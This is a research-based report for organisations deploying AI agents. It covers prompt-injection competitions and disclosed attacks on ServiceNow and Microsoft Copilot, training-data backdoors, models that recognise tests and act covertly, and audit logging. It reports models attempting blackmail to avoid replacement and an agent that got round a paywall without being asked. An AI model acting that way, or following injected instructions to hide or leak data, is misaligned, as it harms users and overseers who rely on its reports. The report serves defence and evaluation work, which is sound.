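The largest tests of prompt injection are public competitions that pay people to break agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Gray Swan ran a second with several model developers and government institutes, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

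| | 2025 competition | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting as agents | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models that nobody broke | None | None |

In the 2025 competition, participants could attack an agent directly in conversation or indirectly, through material it read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Indirect attacks matter for embedded agents because many of them routinely read other people's emails and documents. The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts at each.

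The second competition covered only indirect attacks and added the requirement that the agent's final reply hide what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds if the agent does this and then presents a normal-looking summary. For most scenarios, ordinary code checked the agent's actions and a separate judge scored its reply.

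Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used business and household tools, the type closest to most embedded agents, were more vulnerable on average (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%) or agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%).

An attacker with a 0.5% success rate can still get through by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 1,000. In practice, the chance depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. But successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

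Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single step. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, while a real attacker would often have to guess. But participants couldn't adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to break. The tests used models in simulated settings, not finished products with a vendor's harness.

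The scenarios, the conditions for success and the way of counting attempts all changed between the two competitions, so the lower rates in the second aren't evidence that agents improved. A rerun of 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition provides better evidence of progress. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Even this comparison makes the newer model look somewhat more resistant than it is, because nobody had designed any of the attacks for it.

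A buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer, either. In the second competition, models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation could easily have been chance. The model family mattered more, with Claude and GPT models the hardest to attack successfully. The competition tested models from late 2025, so a deployer should look for results on the version it is using.

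### The best available defences

Training is one defence, and Claude Opus 4.5's results show how much it can achieve and where it still fails. Filters that look for suspicious text are another. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past several defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Those figures may have been accurate for the attacks originally tested, but they didn't predict what would happen once somebody studied the defence and tried to get round it.

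Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take. For example, one component could read a customer's email and fill in a form with only a product code, a quantity and a date. A second component, which can create quotes, would receive the form but not the email. A hidden instruction might still produce an order for 800 chairs, but the form would have no field for requesting another customer's prices. The competition didn't test such designs, so its results don't show how well they work in practice.

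### What a failed attack by the deployer's own team shows

With the vendor's written permission, a deployer can attack its own agent. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If 300 attacks fail, the deployer knows only that those 300 failed on that version of the agent with those settings. It can't use the rule of three to conclude that an attacker's chance of success is at most 1%, because its test attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers will send.

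The choice of attacks can determine a test's result. None of the rerun attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A team that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will probably see few or no attacks succeed, even if skilled attackers could break the model. Gray Swan has published 95 of the competition's attacks, choosing only those that had failed on every closed model. They are a sensible choice for public release but would be a very easy test for an agent built on one of those models.

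The attacker's skill also matters. A few participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. Five groups of attacks worked across several models and scenarios with only minor changes, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of those groups. A deployer's IT staff may not include anyone with similar skill.

The team should repeat each attack several times, because many successful attacks didn't work every time, even on the model they had originally broken. It should also judge each result by the agent's actions, because a tester who read only the replies would have missed most of the successful attacks in the competition, where the task usually included hiding the attack.

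Attack tests are useful for comparing configurations. If 12 of 100 attacks get an agent to change a record, and none do after an administrator removes its permission to edit, the deployer has good evidence that the new setting works. The tests can also show whether staff notice an attack, whether the approval request gives them enough information to refuse, and how long it takes to switch the agent off.

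### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT support requests and other internal work. AppOmni, a company that secures business software, has published two investigations of Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, carried out both. The investigations required detailed knowledge of ServiceNow but no access to the underlying model.

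The first, from November 2025, concerned agents that can find and recruit one another. Costello set up two ready-made ServiceNow agents for an administrator, one that categorised support tickets and one that could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's, and hid instructions in a ticket from that user. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

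AppOmni traced this to three defaults. The available language models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to the others. Agents also normally act with the permissions of the person who starts the task, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. The attacker could therefore use the administrator's access without knowing the password.

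ServiceNow confirmed that it intended the agents to work this way and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Each customer therefore had to change its own settings rather than rely on a fix from the vendor. Customers could put agents with different jobs in separate teams and require approval before any agent edited records or sent email. However, AppOmni believes that most administrators didn't know about the components that let agents find each other.

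### CVE-2025-12420 and the agents nobody had deployed

Costello's second finding, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, was an ordinary security flaw that an agent made much more dangerous. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee without a password, and then direct an AI agent with the employee's permissions. In AppOmni's demonstration, the outsider impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new administrator account. As Willing (2026) notes in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, this took no clever prompt injection. The agent followed the outsider's instructions because the software had accepted the outsider as an administrator.

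Customers had almost no way to see several of the conditions. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret credential to every customer for certain connections to its agents, and a customer looking only at its own system could not tell that others had the same one. ServiceNow also blocked customers from using the usual design tool to open the workflow that started the agents, and hid some of the workflow's code.

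Any active agent could run through the hidden workflow if the user had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed it. According to AppOmni, customers generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after somebody deployed it to a channel, such as a chat window, with Now Assist enabled. ServiceNow installed example agents along with the application, including one that could create records in almost any part of the database, so a customer that had deployed no agents could still have had a powerful one that an attacker could use.

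Human approval protects a deployer only if the software correctly identifies the approver, and in this case it didn't. The agent that created the records was in supervised mode and asked for confirmation before each important step. But it mistook the attacker for the administrator, so the attacker could approve those steps.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow fixed it by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent, and emailed customers. MITRE (2026), which maintains the vulnerability catalogue, published the record on 12 January, about ten weeks after the fix. Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves.

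Two precautions would have helped even a customer unaware of the flaw. According to AppOmni, requiring a second form of identification before linking an outside account to an employee's would have stopped the impersonation. Switching off unused agents would have removed the one in the demonstration, though perhaps not every agent an attacker could have used. ServiceNow's management tool, AI Control Tower, flags agents unused for 90 days.

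### Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined all three risky features. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an employee's question, it could follow the instructions, collect other company data and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

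Other researchers kept finding new ways to attack these agents. In August 2026, Lahav reported in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could let an outsider send prompts to a victim's Copilot and read its answers. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8.

In December, the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, presented three more flaws, described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each attack again began with an email that the victim never opened. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that data could leave through images, files that Copilot created, or the tool Copilot uses to run code. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11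 November and 15 November. At least one therefore remained open for almost three months after Cato reported it.

According to Cato, this happened because Copilot still couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and each new ability created another way for data to leak. This is a problem for any deployer that relies on an old test. A team might have confirmed in 2025 that Copilot couldn't leak data through a particular kind of link, but that test wouldn't have covered a file-creation feature added later.

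### What deployers could have checked themselves

Deployers can see and change many of the settings that make such attacks worse, but finding the flaws usually required people who study one platform for months.

| Case | Within a deployer's reach | What took specialist research |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agents recruiting each other | Which agents share a team, and which tools run without approval | How the defaults combined to expose restricted tickets |
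| CVE-2025-12420 | Which agents are active or unused, and whether linking an account needs a second form of identification | The shared credential and the hidden way to start agents |
| EchoLeak and ReLeak | Which mailboxes, files and connectors Copilot can reach | The routes by which data could leave Microsoft's service |
| ChatMate | Which information an affected employee's account can reach | How a document could give an outsider control of Copilot |

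A deployer may miss such an attack even if it watches its own network closely. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the data came from the agent's own service, so the employee's browser and the company's monitoring of its computers might have shown no trace of it.

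Most organisations can realistically review the middle column once a year. An administrator can list every active agent, including those the vendor installed, and record what each can read, what it can change, where it can send information and which actions need approval. Someone should then try a few forbidden actions from a test account, because the ServiceNow case shows that the settings page may not show everything an agent can do.

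The companies that find these flaws often sell security products, as Cato, Varonis and Rubrik (which published the ChatMate research) do. AppOmni's reports promote AgentGuard, its product for monitoring ServiceNow agents. AppOmni's claim that BodySnatcher was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone had found is best read as marketing. The technical findings are more reliable. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher and credited Costello, and it confirmed the behaviour in the earlier case but didn't consider it a fault.

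Severity ratings for the same flaw can differ. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that Varonis disclosed in June 2026, Microsoft's score was lower than the database's. Varonis called the flaw critical, Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, and the database gave it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. Deployers will learn more from asking what the attacker needed and what the agent could reach in their own tenant than from the scores.

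ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks that used CVE-2025-12420, and Cato said the same of the ReLeak flaws. These statements are some evidence that the flaws did little or no damage before the fixes, but an attack could have left no trace or gone unrecognised. For a less popular product, the absence of publicly reported problems is also weak evidence of safety, since researchers may never have looked at it.

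### Limiting what an agent can reach

A deployer can't test an agent against every possible attack, so many security specialists recommend limiting the damage that a successful one could do. This is sound advice because permissions are much easier to test than an agent's judgement. If an agent's account can't open the payroll folder, the wording of a malicious email makes no difference, provided the software enforces the restriction properly. AppOmni similarly concluded from its first ServiceNow investigation that secure configuration can be more effective than protective instructions in an agent's prompt.

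Limiting an agent's access can also make it less useful. An assistant that can't read email can't find a supplier's message changing a delivery date, and a sales agent that ignores strangers can't win new customers. If every action needs approval, the deployer may save little time, and busy staff may start approving requests without reading them.

Limits can also fail, as when ChatMate escaped from an environment meant to isolate Copilot's code. One of the ReLeak flaws bypassed the same kind of restriction. With CVE-2025-12420, the attacker inherited an administrator's permissions, so restrictions on ordinary employees would have made little difference.

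The objection is strongest for agents whose whole purpose is to combine private information with messages from outside, but much of the access that agents have in practice isn't needed for this. Nobody loses anything when an administrator switches off an example agent that no one has used, or removes a sales agent's access to personnel files. Deployers should make these changes first, without waiting for evidence that an agent is unsafe.

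After that, a deployer can often separate the risky features and still have agents do the work. The wholesaler could let one agent search all its internal documents but read no outside email. A second agent could read customers' emails but have access only to the product list, current stock and the record of the customer who wrote. It could reply only to the address already on that record. A hidden instruction might still produce a wrong quote, but the agent would have no other customer's prices to reveal. The wholesaler would lose the convenience of a single assistant with access to everything, and new customers would have to wait for a person to register them.

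Some jobs can't be divided this neatly. An AI agent assisting an executive may need to read outside email, search confidential files and send replies in the same task. The deployer then has to rely partly on the model's resistance to attack, which it can't measure well. Requiring a person to approve every message that leaves the company is then probably worth the delay, especially if the approver sees the full text, the recipient and any attachments.

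## What can be learned only with access to the model

How well an AI assistant reads and replies to an executive's outside email depends partly on how its model behaves in situations that the deployer hasn't tested. People with more access to the model can investigate that behaviour more thoroughly. Model developers have this access and have begun to share some of it with outside evaluators.

### Levels of access

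| What an evaluator can do | What it adds | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the product | Shows how the whole agent behaves, including the vendor's harness | The deployer |
| Query the model directly | Separates the model from the harness and makes thousands of tests cheap | Anyone with a developer account |
| Read the model's full reasoning | May show why the model chose an action, or that it suspected a test | The model developer and a few outside evaluators |
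| Examine the weights and training | Allows searches inside the model and experimental retraining, and can trace faults to the training data | The model developer; anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but often not its training data |

The weights are the model's parameters. The reasoning is text that many models write before they answer or act. Customers often see only a summary of this text, or none of it.

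As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also needed "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, methods and internal test results.

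The central argument for giving auditors access to the model is that it can receive far more inputs than anyone can try. Auditors who can only send queries have to guess which inputs matter, and without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how the model will respond to the rest. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter stops every bad output during a test, they won't learn what the model would do when the filter misses one. A developer that knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

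With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can retrain the model slightly to see whether abilities that the developer suppressed come back. They can also study its internal state, for example to check whether it changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With queries, they can only collect examples of its answers. If they could show that its internal state contained no trace of the user's politics, they would have stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers in this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly.

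In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who weren't told the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence that querying isn't enough. The successful teams also used several methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed on their own.

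*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum for an audit. These tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks and provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. This is a good argument for deployers, who buy an agent rather than a bare model. However, the paper treats test results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", which isn't true if the model can recognise a test.

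### Hidden triggers

A model may behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. Someone could plant such a trigger, often called a backdoor, by adding documents to the training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public internet.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned training documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An attacker might therefore need to control only a tiny share of the training data. The experiment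 doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a commercial model leak files, because commercial models are much larger and producing gibberish is a simple, harmless behaviour.

A deployer has almost no chance of finding such a trigger by testing. If a phrase occurs in one of every ten million emails, a test with 30,000 randomly chosen emails has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Its rarity doesn't protect the deployer, because whoever planted the trigger can send it at any time. The model developer can search its training data and look for unusual patterns inside the model, though it may not know what to look for either.

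### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make results misleading even if the test covers the right situation.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tried to train two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

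These results are less reassuring because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In experiments that varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being evaluated. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the rate of covert actions in real work could be higher than 0.4%. Someone who saw only the models' actions would have had no reason to doubt that figure.

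A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed internal signals associated with this recognition, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. That experiment requires access to the model's weights.

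A deployer can make its sandbox more realistic and check whether the agent behaves differently there than in a pilot on live orders. A difference is important to know about, although the cause may simply be that live orders are messier. Even if the pilot shows no difference, the agent may still behave differently in situations the pilot didn't include.

### Dispositions that appear only in rare situations

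An unusual combination of circumstances can be enough to produce some behaviour, without a planted trigger or the model recognising a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company as agents with access to email. In one scenario, the agent learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

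Anthropic, which ran the study, designed the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. The 96% therefore measures how often the model acted this way once the situation arose, not how often an office would see it. If such a situation came up once in a million tasks, the overall rate would be about one in a million, and a wholesaler could test the agent on furniture orders for years without seeing the problem.

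Here too, behaviour varied with whether the model thought it was being tested. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the scenario was real, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

This study also qualifies Casper and colleagues' argument, because the researchers found the behaviour without examining any weights. The hard part was thinking of a situation that would reveal it. A deployer could build a similar scenario in its own sandbox, but few deployers have staff who would think of it, and nobody can list every situation worth trying.

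### What developers and evaluators publish

Some developers report tests for these properties in their models' system cards, but very few agents have system cards of their own. Anthropic also publishes risk reports with some passages redacted, and has given outside evaluators the full versions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the unredacted sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its own assessment (METR, 2026).

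For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they monitored their own agents. METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

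Some of these findings apply more directly to a vendor's agent than others. A planted trigger is in the weights, so every agent built on that version of the model could carry it, whatever instructions the vendor adds. The harness may limit the damage, for example if a filter removes the trigger phrase or the agent has no tool for sending files. Findings on evaluation awareness apply less well because it depends on clues in the setting. Anthropic's figure of 13% is a poor guide to how often the same model would recognise a wholesaler's sandbox. Rare dispositions also depend on the agent's instructions, tools and circumstances. The blackmail study is a good reason to ask a vendor how its email agent behaves when the agent's instructions conflict with what it reads, but the study's figure of 96% can't be used as an estimate for that agent.

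The agents in METR's report on the four companies are even less like those in office software. They work inside the companies that built them, where they may help write code and run experiments. A vendor's agent that prepares quotes has different tools and much less opportunity to cause the kind of harm those agents could.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed recent example of outside evaluation. It concerns how fast Anthropic is improving its models, not whether a product built on them is safe, but it shows what readers can and can't learn from an evaluator with unusually good access.

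Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have been surprising.

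With access to the private version of Anthropic's report, METR could make corrections that outsiders with only the public version could not. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

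Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and a company that had to publish everything might let evaluators see much less. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Still, readers can't check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusion, so they have to trust METR.

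There are some reasons to trust METR's findings. METR published findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed, and it had the right to disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

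METR disclosed similar pressures in its report on the four companies. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. None of this makes the conclusions wrong, but METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between developers, which matters to readers who want to make them.

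"Access" can also mean different things. METR tested internal models for the report on the four companies, but Brinsa writes that for the later assessment METR used records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. If an evaluator is said to have had "deep access", a deployer should find out whether that means access to the model, its reasoning, its weights, or documents about it.

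### Outside auditors at six companies

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. The agreement sets deadlines for a voluntary accord from September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes that accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". The companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then.

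The auditors have no deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the listed commitments do not include publishing the findings. Deployers may therefore see only an announcement that an auditor exists. Anthropic has gone further by saying that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger system, in which boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full audit report and outsiders may get a summarised or redacted version. The paper also defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and the second requires more private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry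 out an audit at either of the top two levels. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they have an interest in more audits, but admitting that the strongest audits aren't yet possible doesn't serve that interest.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. Readers of a financial audit know which accounting rules the auditor applied, whereas readers of a model audit may get an expert's opinion without knowing what would have changed it.

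*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors need a minimum level of access to give reasonable assurance and can give only limited assurance without it. If they see a company's policies but not how it applies them, they can assess what the company intends but not whether the policies work.

The commitment covers only some of the companies behind an embedded agent. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the six companies, but HubSpot and Microsoft, which build Breeze and Copilot Cowork on those developers' models, are not, so the promised audits need not cover either vendor's harness. A deployer can ask its vendor which model version the developer's auditor examined, what access the auditor had, and whether any important conclusion rests on evidence withheld from readers. The audit's date also matters, because Brundage and colleagues warn that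 changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Whether a deployer needs this evidence

Severe hidden misbehaviour could get past many of a deployer's other checks at once. An agent that recognised tests would pass them, and it could write a misleading summary for the person approving its work. A certificate for the vendor's procedures would still be accurate, but it wouldn't reveal the misbehaviour. The same model may serve thousands of customers, so an input that triggered the misbehaviour for one could trigger it for all of them. Ordinary faults are easier to manage because they usually show up in complaints and corrections.

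Real incidents lend some support to this concern. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic confirmed that Claude, during an internal statistics project, got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia without anyone asking it to. The data were aggregate totals, and Anthropic reported that Claude had accessed no individual voter records. Even so, the agent exceeded its authority to complete an ordinary office task.

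Yet most deployers will lose far more to ordinary faults than to hidden misbehaviour. If a wholesaler's agent makes errors in 6% of 10,000 quotes a year, staff have 600 quotes to correct. Better product data might reduce that number, but knowledge of the model's weights will not. Narrow permissions also limit what a model can do if it misbehaves in hidden ways, just as they limit a successful attack.

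The need for this evidence therefore depends on the worst thing the agent could do with the access it has. For a quoting agent whose drafts staff check against the original email, waiting for a model audit would probably cost more than it saved. The evidence matters more for an agent that can create administrator accounts, release payments or change software used by thousands of people, because one bad action might be irreversible. A deployer that can't narrow those permissions has good reason to ask for outside evidence about the model, and to refuse the agent that access if the vendor has none. Small deployers can't commission such an investigation, but a regulator or a group of large customers could press for one on behalf of everyone who uses the same model.

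## What logs can prove about an agent's actions

Outside audits of a model concern what an agent built on it might do. Once the agent has acted, a deployer mostly has to rely on logs to find out what it did. If a customer tells the furniture wholesaler that its agent has emailed them another customer's price list, the wholesaler will want to know whether the agent sent the email, which files it opened beforehand, what it was responding to and whether anybody approved the message.

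Staff will look first in the audit log, the record of users' and agents' actions that the vendor's software gives customers. The harness, the code that runs the agent, usually writes the entries about the agent, so the main record of what the agent did comes from the same code that ran it.

### What Microsoft records about Copilot

Microsoft creates an audit record automatically when somebody uses Copilot, if the organisation has auditing switched on. The record identifies the user, the time and the application, such as Word or Outlook. It also lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to produce its answer. For each item it can show the sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, whether the attempt succeeded, and any policy that blocked it.

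If the user was working with an agent, the record has fields for the agent's name and version, and for the name, version and publisher of the model. Deployers often have no other way to find out these details about the model. An administrator who sorts the records by model version can see when the version changed, even if nobody announced it, and rerun the organisation's tests.

Two more fields mark possible attacks, one for items in which Microsoft detected prompt injection and one for prompts that looked like a jailbreak, an attempt by the user to get round the model's rules. A mark is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing happened. Microsoft can mark only the attacks it recognises, and its protections stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks.

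Microsoft stores what the user asked and what Copilot answered in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, not in the audit record. Compliance staff can search that folder with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence in legal cases. For the price-list complaint, the audit record might show that Copilot opened the list for a particular employee at 10:14, but staff would need the conversation text to see whether the employee had asked for the list.

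A keyword search may return only part of a Copilot conversation, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog by an employee posting as davidrobbins. A search option adds the messages from 12 hours before and after each match. Copilot also saves "memories", information about a user that it draws on later. These could help explain an odd answer, but the user can delete them because legal holds and retention policies don't cover them.

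Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about some of what its audit log records. Microsoft says on one page about agents built in Copilot Studio that prompts and responses "are captured in the unified audit log" (Microsoft), but says in its logging guide for the same agents that the log holds only an identifier for the transcript. Its pages also conflict on whether the log covers administrators' changes to Copilot. A deployer can settle such questions by changing a setting, asking Copilot something and looking at the resulting records.

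Logs leave out some activity. Microsoft doesn't record which device the user was on, and it doesn't support auditing of Copilot in Teams if transcripts are off. It also doesn't log activity with Copilot Studio agents on some channels, or when the user has no Microsoft 365 licence.

| Record | Contents | Cost and lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit records | User, time, items opened, agent, model and attack flags | Part of standard auditing; 180 days by default |
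| Prompts and responses | The text, stored in the user's mailbox | Depends on the deployer's retention policy |
| Copilot memories | Saved information about the user | Until the user or an administrator deletes them |
| Agent 365 activity data | Agent runs, tool calls, model calls, timing, errors and sometimes inputs and outputs | Separate licence; 30 days |
| Audit records for other companies' AI applications | Users' and administrators' interactions | A charge based on the number of records; 180 days |

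Data from Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents, comes closest to a step-by-step account of what an agent did. Microsoft stores none of it until the customer starts a trial or buys a licence, so a deployer that buys one after an incident will have no Agent 365 record of that incident. If the agent comes from another company, its developer chooses what data to send. Customers also need an Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 subscription to view agents' activity in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, according to an April notice from Microsoft (2026).

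Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, slightly less than the six months for which the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs. Its premium auditing service keeps some other records for a year, including those from Exchange and SharePoint, but keeps Copilot's for longer than 180 days only if the deployer sets a longer period. Keeping records for up to a year requires an E5 or similar licence for the user whose activity created them, and keeping them for up to ten years also requires an add-on. A new retention policy doesn't apply to records that already exist. Customers may take more than six months to complain, so a deployer that doesn't want to pay for longer storage should export the records it needs on a schedule.

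ServiceNow has put more emphasis on limits that its software enforces while an agent works. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) describes AI Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's permitted actions, the systems it can reach and the person accountable for it. In a demonstration, a customer-service agent could make refunds below $25. The software allowed an $18 refund and rejected a $40 refund because it needed human review.

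An investigator would want both a record of what an agent did, such as Microsoft's audit record of what Copilot opened, and a passport showing what the agent was allowed to do. Permission to refund $25 isn't evidence that the agent refunded anything. ServiceNow's customers should ask what each check writes to a log, whether that includes the amount and the recipient, and how long the entry is kept.

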